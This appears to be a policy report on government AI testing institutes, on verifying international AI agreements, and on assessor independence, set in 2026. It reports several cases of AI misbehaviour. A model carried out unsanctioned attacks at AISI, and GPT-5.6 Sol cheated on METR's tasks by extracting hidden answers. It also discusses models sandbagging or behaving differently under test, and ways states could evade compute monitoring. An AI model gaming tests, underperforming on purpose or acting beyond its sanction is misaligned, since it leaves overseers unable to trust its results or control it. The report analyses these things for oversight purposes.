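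AISI then studied the behaviour in simulations, without exposing anyone to it. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than the company's earlier models had. The episode led to a useful finding, but the accident had gone on for up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI's authority rests on handling dangerous models safely, and many such accidents would undermine it.

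### The directors' letter

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. He read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day and had it published that afternoon.

The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it highly uncertain how far this process would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without people, which they called recursive self-improvement. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), they were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control AI. They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that they knew of no reliable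 evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham went a little further, saying that self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months." The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributes this remark to the letter, but in the transcript it is Burnham's own comment between two quotations. The attribution matters because the directors had been careful to say how little they knew.

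Soon after the letter, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He wanted humans to keep control of AI and independent experts to check how companies managed the risks. He had also been talking to company leaders and other governments, so the letter was not his only reason for acting. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

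The passages Burnham read out contain no figures for diplomats to argue about, unlike the Geneva experts' report of 1958. The passages explain why governments might want an agreement, but the terms governments can negotiate will have to come from the standards.

### One American centre with three names

The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganised it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (House Science Committee, 2026). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House had told agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents, according to GovCIO's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers*.

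The centre tests models through voluntary agreements. In 2024 the centre and its British counterpart jointly examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In May 2026 it announced renegotiated agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the agreements allow testing in classified environments, where testers can use secret information about weapons or vulnerabilities.

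NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's official tasks. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour and compares them with American ones. For more sensitive questions, it works with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies. ACDA also had to rely on larger departments for secret data.

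Several of its recent results concern foreign models. It assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released the model in June 2026. The next month, it and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at cyberattacks. Testers can download open models like these without asking the developer, but they need the company's consent to test closed American models.

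Unlike AISI, the centre is also supposed to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help the United States dominate international standards. A foreign negotiator would have some reason to ask whether its technical findings were meant to serve those aims, much as the Soviets questioned the purpose of the American data in 1959.

Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, gave more agencies a part in testing. According to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), it called for a process to measure models' cyber capabilities and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials must consult NIST, among other agencies, about this process. The order also set up a voluntary framework for AI developers to work with the government.

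A bill in the House of Representatives would establish the centre in law. At present, a commerce secretary can rewrite its tasks, as Lutnick did in 2025. ACDA's statute protected the agency only partly, but it meant that only an act of Congress could abolish it.

### Legal powers in Brussels

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and gets its powers from the AI Act. It supervises companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Companies releasing new models have had to meet the Act's requirements since 2 August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them for the first year. Providers of models already on the market when the requirements took effect generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as explained in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

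The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, the Office can demand information and access to a model for evaluation, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike AISI, the Office does not, in theory, have to depend on companies' goodwill.

The Office calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice", and it expected to continue or even intensify them after August. In these talks, its staff review how a company assesses and reduces the most serious risks, known in the Act as systemic risks. Starting with talks is sensible for an office that is still learning, since a formal case would give companies more reason to guard what they tell it. The threat of a fine also gives them a reason to answer. But each discussion is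 between the Office and one company, so outsiders have little evidence of what the talks achieve.

The Commission had already investigated an AI product under another law, the Digital Services Act. In January 2026 it opened a case against X over sexual images made with the company's Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That case concerned content that had appeared on a social network. But to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the Office needs people who can design and run the tests.

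The EU AI Office's main weakness is that it has too few such people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found that the Office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate. The study recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission was adding staff as enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Pour Demain's target is higher than the "over 100" technical staff AISI reports, but the two numbers cover different work, since Pour Demain's would presumably also include lawyers and officials who handle cases.

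### The scale of VELA and ACDA

American consumer prices have risen about elevenfold since 1960 and slightly more than doubled since 1995. The following table uses those changes to convert the amounts for earlier programmes to rough 2026 dollars, and converts the British sums at $1.34 to the pound.

| Programme | Sum at the time, per year | In 2026 dollars, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Berkner panel's proposed research, 1959 | $18 million | about $200 million |
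| VELA Uniform, fiscal year 1961, as an annual rate | $66 million | about $730 million |
| VELA seismology, average for 1959 to 1969 | $20 million | about $210 million |
| ACDA, 1995 | $61.2 million | about $130 million |
| Seismic data centre at Arlington, mid-1990s | $30 million | about $65 million |
| AISI, research budget for 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60 million | about $80 million |
| AISI, with the October 2026 addition | £90 million | about $120 million |

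The last line assumes that the extra £120 million covers the same four years. If AISI has to spend it faster, its budget will be higher at first and then fall.

AISI's budget is therefore close to ACDA's in its last years, and a little over half of what the United States spent on VELA's seismology in an average year. At its peak rate, VELA Uniform spent about six times as much as AISI does. Many of ACDA's 200 to 300 people were diplomats and lawyers, so AISI may well have more technical staff than ACDA ever did. The table omits the American centre, CAISI, because NIST's description of it gives neither its staff nor its budget, and omits the AI Office because it does much besides testing.

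The comparison is inexact for several reasons. Consumer prices are a poor guide to the cost of hiring AI researchers or renting computers. VELA spent much of its money on drilling, large arrays and explosions. Its seismologists had to pay for many of the events they measured, whereas AI companies pay to train the models that AISI tests. VELA also belonged to a superpower, while Britain is a much smaller country that shares the job with others.

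AISI's results also go out of date faster than seismic records did. Seismologists in the 1980s could reuse records from the 1960s because the rock under Nevada and Kazakhstan had not changed. AISI's measurements of a model remain true of that model, but companies release better models within a few months, and the institute has to start testing again.

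## What governments cannot yet measure or check about AI

AISI and CAISI test models that companies hand over or have already published. A government checking whether a rival state was keeping an AI agreement could not count on either kind of access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides that government's task into confirming that the other country's computing work matches its declarations and confirming that it has no large undeclared computers. Test ban negotiators worried mostly about undeclared activity, because a complete ban left no explosions to declare. An AI agreement would probably allow most AI work, so inspectors would have to check declared work as well as look for undeclared computers.

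### A number to limit

The test ban negotiators argued over seismic magnitudes and later over kilotons. The nearest equivalent for AI is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform during training, when a model learns from data. More operations have generally produced more capable models, and anyone who knows the type and number of chips and how long they ran can estimate the total.

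Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the company gets only 40% of that. The total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This company would pass that threshold after 29 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them, four of which set a ceiling on training operations. The company would reach the lowest ceiling, 10^24, within three days and the highest, 10^27, after almost eight years. A treaty would also have to define an operation, since an H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as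 16-bit ones.

Governments cannot yet check for themselves the computing totals that companies report. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to do so.

The number's meaning also changes as algorithms improve. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses estimates that algorithms currently become three times as efficient each year, and that the gain might fall to 50% a year if an agreement also restricted research. The following table applies both rates to the example and shows what an equally capable model would need later if the chips stayed the same.

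| Years later | Operations, efficiency tripling yearly | Chips for 90 days | Operations, efficiency rising 50% yearly | Chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3,300 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6,700 |
| 2 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 4,400 |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 370 | 9.2 × 10^24 | 3,000 |

At the faster rate, a company that kept to the original limit could, two years later, train a model that would have taken nine times as many operations when the limit was set. Estimating a model's ability from the operations used to train it would be harder than estimating an explosion's yield from its seismic magnitude, because inspectors would have to recalibrate every year and companies keep their best algorithms secret. A treaty would need a procedure for revising its limit, which the Geneva experts of 1958 failed to provide.

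### Counting chips

A computing operation leaves no trace that an inspector can find later, so most proposals start with the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because one training run could be split across several small centres.

Tracking would begin at the factories. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and shipping to a registered data centre. Governments would declare the chips already in use. Inspectors would then visit, count those chips and install cameras to show whether any left the building. Finally, they would compare the declarations with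 production and sales records.

The records already cover most advanced AI chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, but the company in the example would need only 1% of those.

Governments also lack an organisation to receive the declarations. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 IAEA tools and looked for AI equivalents. She rated hardware inventories low in feasibility for now, because they require an authority that can compel companies to submit them. Export controls could provide some practice in the meantime. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes live video tours directed by an auditor, and short-notice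 requests for a buyer to send back randomly chosen chips.

### Finding hidden data centres

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The cooling equipment is the most distinctive feature, but a centre with 1,000 chips may have cooling like that of an ordinary building, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten take the 10-megawatt figure from a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller centres. If the figure is roughly right, the training run in the example would be near the limit of detection today, and a run producing an equally capable model a year later would be well below it.

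Electricity use could reveal smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. The chips also run day and night, which most businesses do not. A small cluster on its own meter would stand out. Utilities already find illegal cannabis farms of similar size this way.

A cluster inside a larger factory or office would be harder to spot, and inspectors would have to visit some of the possible hosts at random. If there are N possible hosts, k of them conceal a cluster and inspectors visit n, the chance that they miss every cluster is roughly

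(1 − n/N)^k

Parshall estimates that the United States has 235,000 suitable hosts. Someone using clusters of 16 chips would need about 131 of them to perform 10^26 operations in two years. Inspectors would need to make about 5,300 visits over the two years to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A run of 10^25 operations would need only 13 hosts, and inspectors would need about 48,000 visits for the same chance of finding one. The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every cluster they visit.

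It also assumes they can trust the electricity data. This is reasonable for a government looking for lawbreakers at home, but a government hiding its own data centre would control the meters. Seismologists did not have this problem, because waves from a Soviet test reached Norway whether or not Moscow agreed.

### Telling training from other work

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to work out what its chips are doing. The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Power use doesn't follow this regular pattern when the chips are answering users' requests.

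Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. When the operator did not try to disguise the training, the program identified at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, checking a centre every five minutes would still produce about three false alarms a day. They also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. One worked well over five minutes, but the program still caught at least 87% of those runs over a day. In small experiments, training with this disguise also took roughly two to four times as much computing.

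These results come from simulated power data, and other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm could fool the program. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used real measurements, but from only one chip. Kimpson recorded the chip's electric current during permitted work and had a program flag anything that looked different. The program caught all 188 periods of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitors on 10,000 chips would give about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need some way of combining the readings.

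The method also fails if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors are recording the permitted work. The monitor may then treat training as normal and never raise an alarm. CLOUD GAP's inspectors had a similar problem in 1967, when plant technicians could alter the samples and equipment.

### Keeping and checking records

Inspectors would not have to guess from the power supply if they had reliable records of the work. The operator would log every job, including its code, data, chips and running time. It could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each log so that inspectors could detect any later change. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of some jobs and check whether the results matched. They would then add up the confirmed chip-hours and check whether the remaining chip-hours were enough for a forbidden training run.

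The last step requires nearly complete records. Even if inspectors in the example accounted for 95% of the chip-hours, the remaining 5% would be enough for about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, more than the strictest proposed ceiling.

Rerunning the jobs would expose the company's code, so it would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak. Building one raises the same difficulties as building the information barriers for warheads. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a scheme that would need such a centre as well as special monitoring hardware in ordinary ones. It concludes that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious work could probably make verification possible.

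Chips could also count their own operations. H100s already have counters that do this, but engineers built them for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's basic software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and another four years to deploy enough of them. He argues that tampering need not be impossible as long as it leaves evidence, which is also how the IAEA's seals work.

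### Studying evasion and rehearsing inspections

Albert Latter's big hole theory forced the test ban negotiators to consider how far a cheat would go. Researchers have begun to ask the same question about AI. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a serious problem. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. The ships and factories needed to build an underwater centre would also be easier to notice than the centre itself. The researchers think a cheat would more likely build underground or disguise the centre as a factory.

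Decoupling was tested with a nuclear explosion in a salt cavity, whereas most studies of how to evade AI verification still rely on calculations and small experiments. Inspections of AI data centres have been practised even less. Inspectors would check the chips against the inventory, install meters, select records to re-run and interview staff. They could also limit the capacity of the cables between groups of chips, leaving enough to answer users but too little for the groups to train a large model together. Companies would want managed access, as at chemical plants, to protect their code and models.

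Baker and colleagues think whistleblower schemes and interviews could start with little preparation, but they expect that states could evade the technical methods until those methods improve. They recommend pilot programmes and teams that try to defeat the equipment, much as CLOUD GAP did in the 1960s.

### Why test scores make poor limits

Limiting what a model can do would be more direct than limiting its training. A treaty could ban the release of any model that scored above a certain level on a test of biological weapons knowledge. But AISI has warned that a model may score low only because the testers used too little computing power.

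A company could also train a model to do badly on the test, or change the model afterwards. Models can often distinguish tests from real use, so they may behave differently in each. Scher and Thiergart add that the other side would need proof that the tested model is the one in use. They warn that even with that proof, the science of testing may be too immature to establish many of the properties governments care about.

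*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares checking AI systems with verifying the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked much the same by measuring neutrons, and experts on both sides could agree on what a neutron detector should show. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, know of no comparable measurement that would reveal a harmful AI system before it did harm.

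Governments could still use test scores to decide when a model needs closer examination. A mistake would then create some extra work, whereas a mistake in a score used as a legal limit could lead to a false accusation or hide a real violation.

### Does counting suit a general-purpose technology?

Sceptics doubt that arms control is the right model for AI. Unlike a nuclear warhead, which has one use, the same AI model can help a student, a hospital or an army, so a limit on training would restrict all of them. Fujimoto and Benz, citing Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, list three further differences: private companies lead AI development, AI is digital, and it improves faster than diplomats negotiate.

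Research is even harder to limit than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, which found that about half had required less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. He wants governments to restrict some research because limits on computing would otherwise lose their effect, but this would mean monitoring scientists and reviewing their code. Many governments and researchers would find that much harder to accept than counting chips.

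Part of this argument has good replies. Chemicals are general-purpose too, and the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with that by setting thresholds and inspecting civilian plants. Many ideas that work in small AI experiments fail in large ones, so developers still need big computers to find out which are useful. A treaty also does not have to cap anything. Harack and colleagues think that agreements to share knowledge about risks, or to pool resources for a common project, could be verified now, within political limits.

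A fixed ceiling would soon become outdated, as the sceptics say, but one that governments revised regularly could still slow the largest projects for some years, especially while so few factories make the chips. It would do little about small models or new uses of existing models.

### Staff and shared data

Someone also has to turn these methods into terms that governments can sign, as ACDA did for the test ban. For AI, one of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a private group in California where Scher works. The draft would require registration of clusters above a certain size, in most cases 16 H100s. Officials could start from this draft, but no government department has had to defend it against another's objections.

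Rivals have little shared data on which to base such terms. In the 1980s, American seismologists could check their government's accusations against open earthquake bulletins. Kimpson has published his recordings of the single chip, but companies and governments keep most data on large training runs and dangerous abilities secret. Krawec suggests starting with a public database of company announcements, research papers and chip shipments, modelled on one the IAEA keeps for nuclear matters. Researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Because it would contain mostly what companies chose to reveal, researchers might use it to identify a possible undeclared project, but they could seldom confirm or rule one out.

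### What governments could check in cryptography

Governments were much better prepared when AI companies reported discoveries in cryptography. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to protect data from future quantum computers. An unreleased AI model had found the results, including a new attack. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack did not break the American standards, though they expected the attack to improve. On 3 December NIST, where CAISI is based, said it had made its own assessment and remained confident in the standards.

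They could answer within days because the standards were public and cryptographers agreed on what it meant to break them. A computer could also check the proofs, so nobody needed access to the model that had produced them. An official who wants to know whether a model could help build a biological weapon has no such proof to check and must rely on tests whose meaning experts still dispute.

The agencies' cryptographers had the expertise to assess weaknesses that AI companies found, but only if the companies disclosed them. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about weaknesses they had found. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that week that there were separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption already in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

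### What the 2026 proposals would need

The United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the two presidents met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

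The incident channel could be useful fairly soon, but the two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, how quickly to report it and which technical staff would answer questions. The promise about military decisions would be much harder to check. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI weapons to still be hard to verify even after five years of work, because armies will not show a rival how their systems work.

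The two countries could learn more from an experiment like the one at the nuclear test sites in 1988. Each could train a model of an agreed size in one of its own data centres while engineers from the other measured the power use and checked the records. If the model used public code and data, neither side would need to reveal much. The two sides would learn how large the errors are outside a simulation and whether each accepts the other's instruments.

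The British Prime Minister's Office has set out a broader plan. It wants the G20 to agree in 2027 on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

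Reporting and independent checks could become treaty terms if governments agreed on deadlines, access and what to do about a refusal. Public confidence is an aim, so inspectors could not test whether a country had complied with it. Human control is the most important of the four but has the least science behind it. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the November letter in which AISI's directors wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend. Governments could promise to stop a system that went wrong, but could not yet show one another that they would notice the problem in time.

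The plan also "needs the US and China on board", according to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026). Past treaties suggest that those two might accept stricter checks between themselves than the whole G20 would. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, gave the verification in each of 31 arms control agreements a score out of 100. START I, between Washington and Moscow, got 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention got 19. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, but the highest scores mostly went to agreements between two powers with similar reasons and abilities to demand inspections.

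Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which would help those that cannot test models themselves. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that his government would seek an international agreement before passing its own AI law. Britain would then ask other countries to accept independent checks that AISI still has no legal power to demand at home.

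## Keeping government assessors independent of AI companies

Britain's proposed compact calls for independent experts to check how companies manage risks. AISI and CAISSI can usually examine an unreleased model only if the company that built it agrees. An assessor can depend on a company for access, money, people, tools or permission to publish, and one that avoids some of these may still depend on the company for others. METR, the private group that AISI planned to bring in after its July accident, takes no money from AI companies but has needed their consent to publish some of its work.

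### Access

A company that voluntarily gives government testers access to its models can stop, and it decides which version they get and how early. Testers who will need the next model therefore have a reason to play down the faults of this one. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) was in a similar position when it wanted weapons data from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, outlines the American terms. CAISI may test models before and after release, and experts from other agencies can take part. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements" as a result, so a company can apparently ignore a bad result. The commerce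 secretary had also made the centre the industry's main point of contact in government, so the staff who look for faults in a model also manage relations with its developer.

Even an assessor with good access may have to rely on what the company says. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release to estimate how long a software task could be, in human working time, before the model failed half the time (METR, 2026). The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer, and the result depended on how METR counted those attempts.

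| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but METR had to use the company's figures to reach it.

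In September AISI lost access at the US government's request. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

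Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI and offered it only to a group of American organisations. The request also reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* gives the same date for METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5, done in partnership with Anthropic. A private group had therefore examined a model that the British government's own testers reportedly could not.

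The White House soon reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a Telegraph report of 11 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access and conclude that AISI can no longer take access for granted. Few models came out in that time, so the direct loss was probably small. But good relations with the companies had not been enough to guarantee access.

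### Money

An assessor funded by fees from the companies it tests has a reason to please them. AISI and CAISSI are funded by their governments, so they don't face the usual form of this problem, but CAISSI has the difficulty of a small budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. That is roughly a hundred-thousandth of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation by investors, as reported by Fortune (2026).

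OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. An agency whose budget grows when AI companies speak up for it has some reason to stay on good terms with them, even though CAISI plainly needs the money and OpenAI may simply want a tester whose findings people believe.

METR relies on donations and refuses any made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading AI companies. It does accept large amounts of free use of those companies' models. Long tests are expensive, so without this free use METR would have to raise more money or test less. AISI also funds METR, and the EU's AI Office pays it for technical help, so neither can treat METR as a completely independent second opinion.

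Assessors who depend on a sponsor's money can still judge independently, as NORSAR's findings on Soviet yields showed. But NORSAR had its own records, which its American sponsor could not take away.

### People

Most people who know how to test these models learned by working on them. Former employees of an AI company may still own shares in it, have friends there or hope to return. Some may have left because they distrusted the company, which could bias them against it. The nuclear weapons laboratories posed a similar problem when they advised on a test ban.

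In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. The department gave a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), thanking Burns and saying it had decided to go in another direction.

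Burns's recent employment at Anthropic was a legitimate concern, since he would have overseen tests of its models. But the same objection applied to OpenAI, and the reported complaint was about Anthropic. This suggests the political quarrel mattered at least as much as the conflict of interest. The government could have barred Burns from decisions about both companies, but a director who could not judge two of the leading developers would have been of limited use.

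His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July without a public explanation, according to the Ukrainian report *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). Choosing somebody from outside the AI companies had avoided the conflict of interest, but after about three months the centre again had no permanent director.

A company's influence may also come through its investors. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes Biden White House staff who had ties to a non-profit funded by a major Anthropic investor, and who later supported policies Anthropic favoured. Some people called this a conflict of interest. The staff were policy advisers, not technical assessors, and their support for those policies is weak evidence that money influenced them. Still, disclosure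 rules limited to salaries and shares could miss connections that critics care about.

METR's written policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain in its reports on companies. Apollo Research, another private testing group, described its own rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). These self-imposed rules are useful because outsiders can cite them to hold the groups to them, but no regulator enforces them.

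### Tools

Whoever writes a test decides what it measures and which answers count as dangerous. CAISSI has shared the work of writing tests with Scale AI, a company that builds them for governments and private customers, under a joint research agreement announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first result, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes.

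Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. Scale then tested about 30 leading models, which typically got about half the questions right. The best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might have a harmful use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

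Scale says the government chose chemistry as the subject and should be the one to analyse the results and make policy. These are sensible limits. But Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, also said that the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in any field the government cared about. If CAISI accepted that offer, it might eventually know how to run tests without knowing how to write them. It would then struggle to notice a badly chosen question or to replace Scale.

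Fenkell also explained that the questions have to stay secret because models learn widely distributed tests, which makes their scores less meaningful. But secrecy also makes the test harder for outsiders to check. The IAEA could check its Los Alamos plutonium counters against a known sample, but chemists have no model whose danger is already known to check DualChem against. The nearest substitute would be for CAISSI to have a second group write its own questions and see whether the models ranked in the same order.

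Public tools make government assessors less dependent on suppliers. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Several other national institutes and independent testers use it, including some in the United States. In its June progress report, METR (2026) says it has released Hawk, a platform for running very large numbers of tests, for use by others, including at least one government unit. Anyone can look for mistakes in open software, but if most institutes use the same program, they may all miss the same mistake.

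### Permission to publish

An assessor that needs a company's approval to publish may leave out the worst findings, or word them so the company will accept them. Readers cannot tell, because they see only the published version. Some of the early studies showing that Washington overestimated Soviet yields needed clearance from the Defense Department, which granted it.

METR has been unusually open about its terms, which have varied by project. In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR warned that its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude should not count as audits. Sato, who works at METR, later listed what METR had cut from its report on GPT-5. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot assessment involving several companies.

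| Project | METR's freedom to publish |
|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | No right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI reviewed the report; METR cut some details, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Companies saw a draft a week ahead as a courtesy, without a right to approve it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report |

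METR says OpenAI's reviews of the two GPT reports did not change its conclusions or tone. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the GPT-5.6 report only for confidential information. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

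A less visible weakness of the risk report is that METR offered companies a "silent exit", apparently a way to leave the pilot without a public announcement. METR says its need for good working relationships affected this choice. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published assessments will make the industry look safer than it is, even if every sentence is accurate. METR also removed some supporting details without marking the omissions.

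### The White House and CAISSI

An assessor that is independent of companies can still face pressure from politicians, who may want to bury a finding that embarrasses an industry they support or exaggerate one about a company they dislike. CAISI is exposed to both kinds of pressure.

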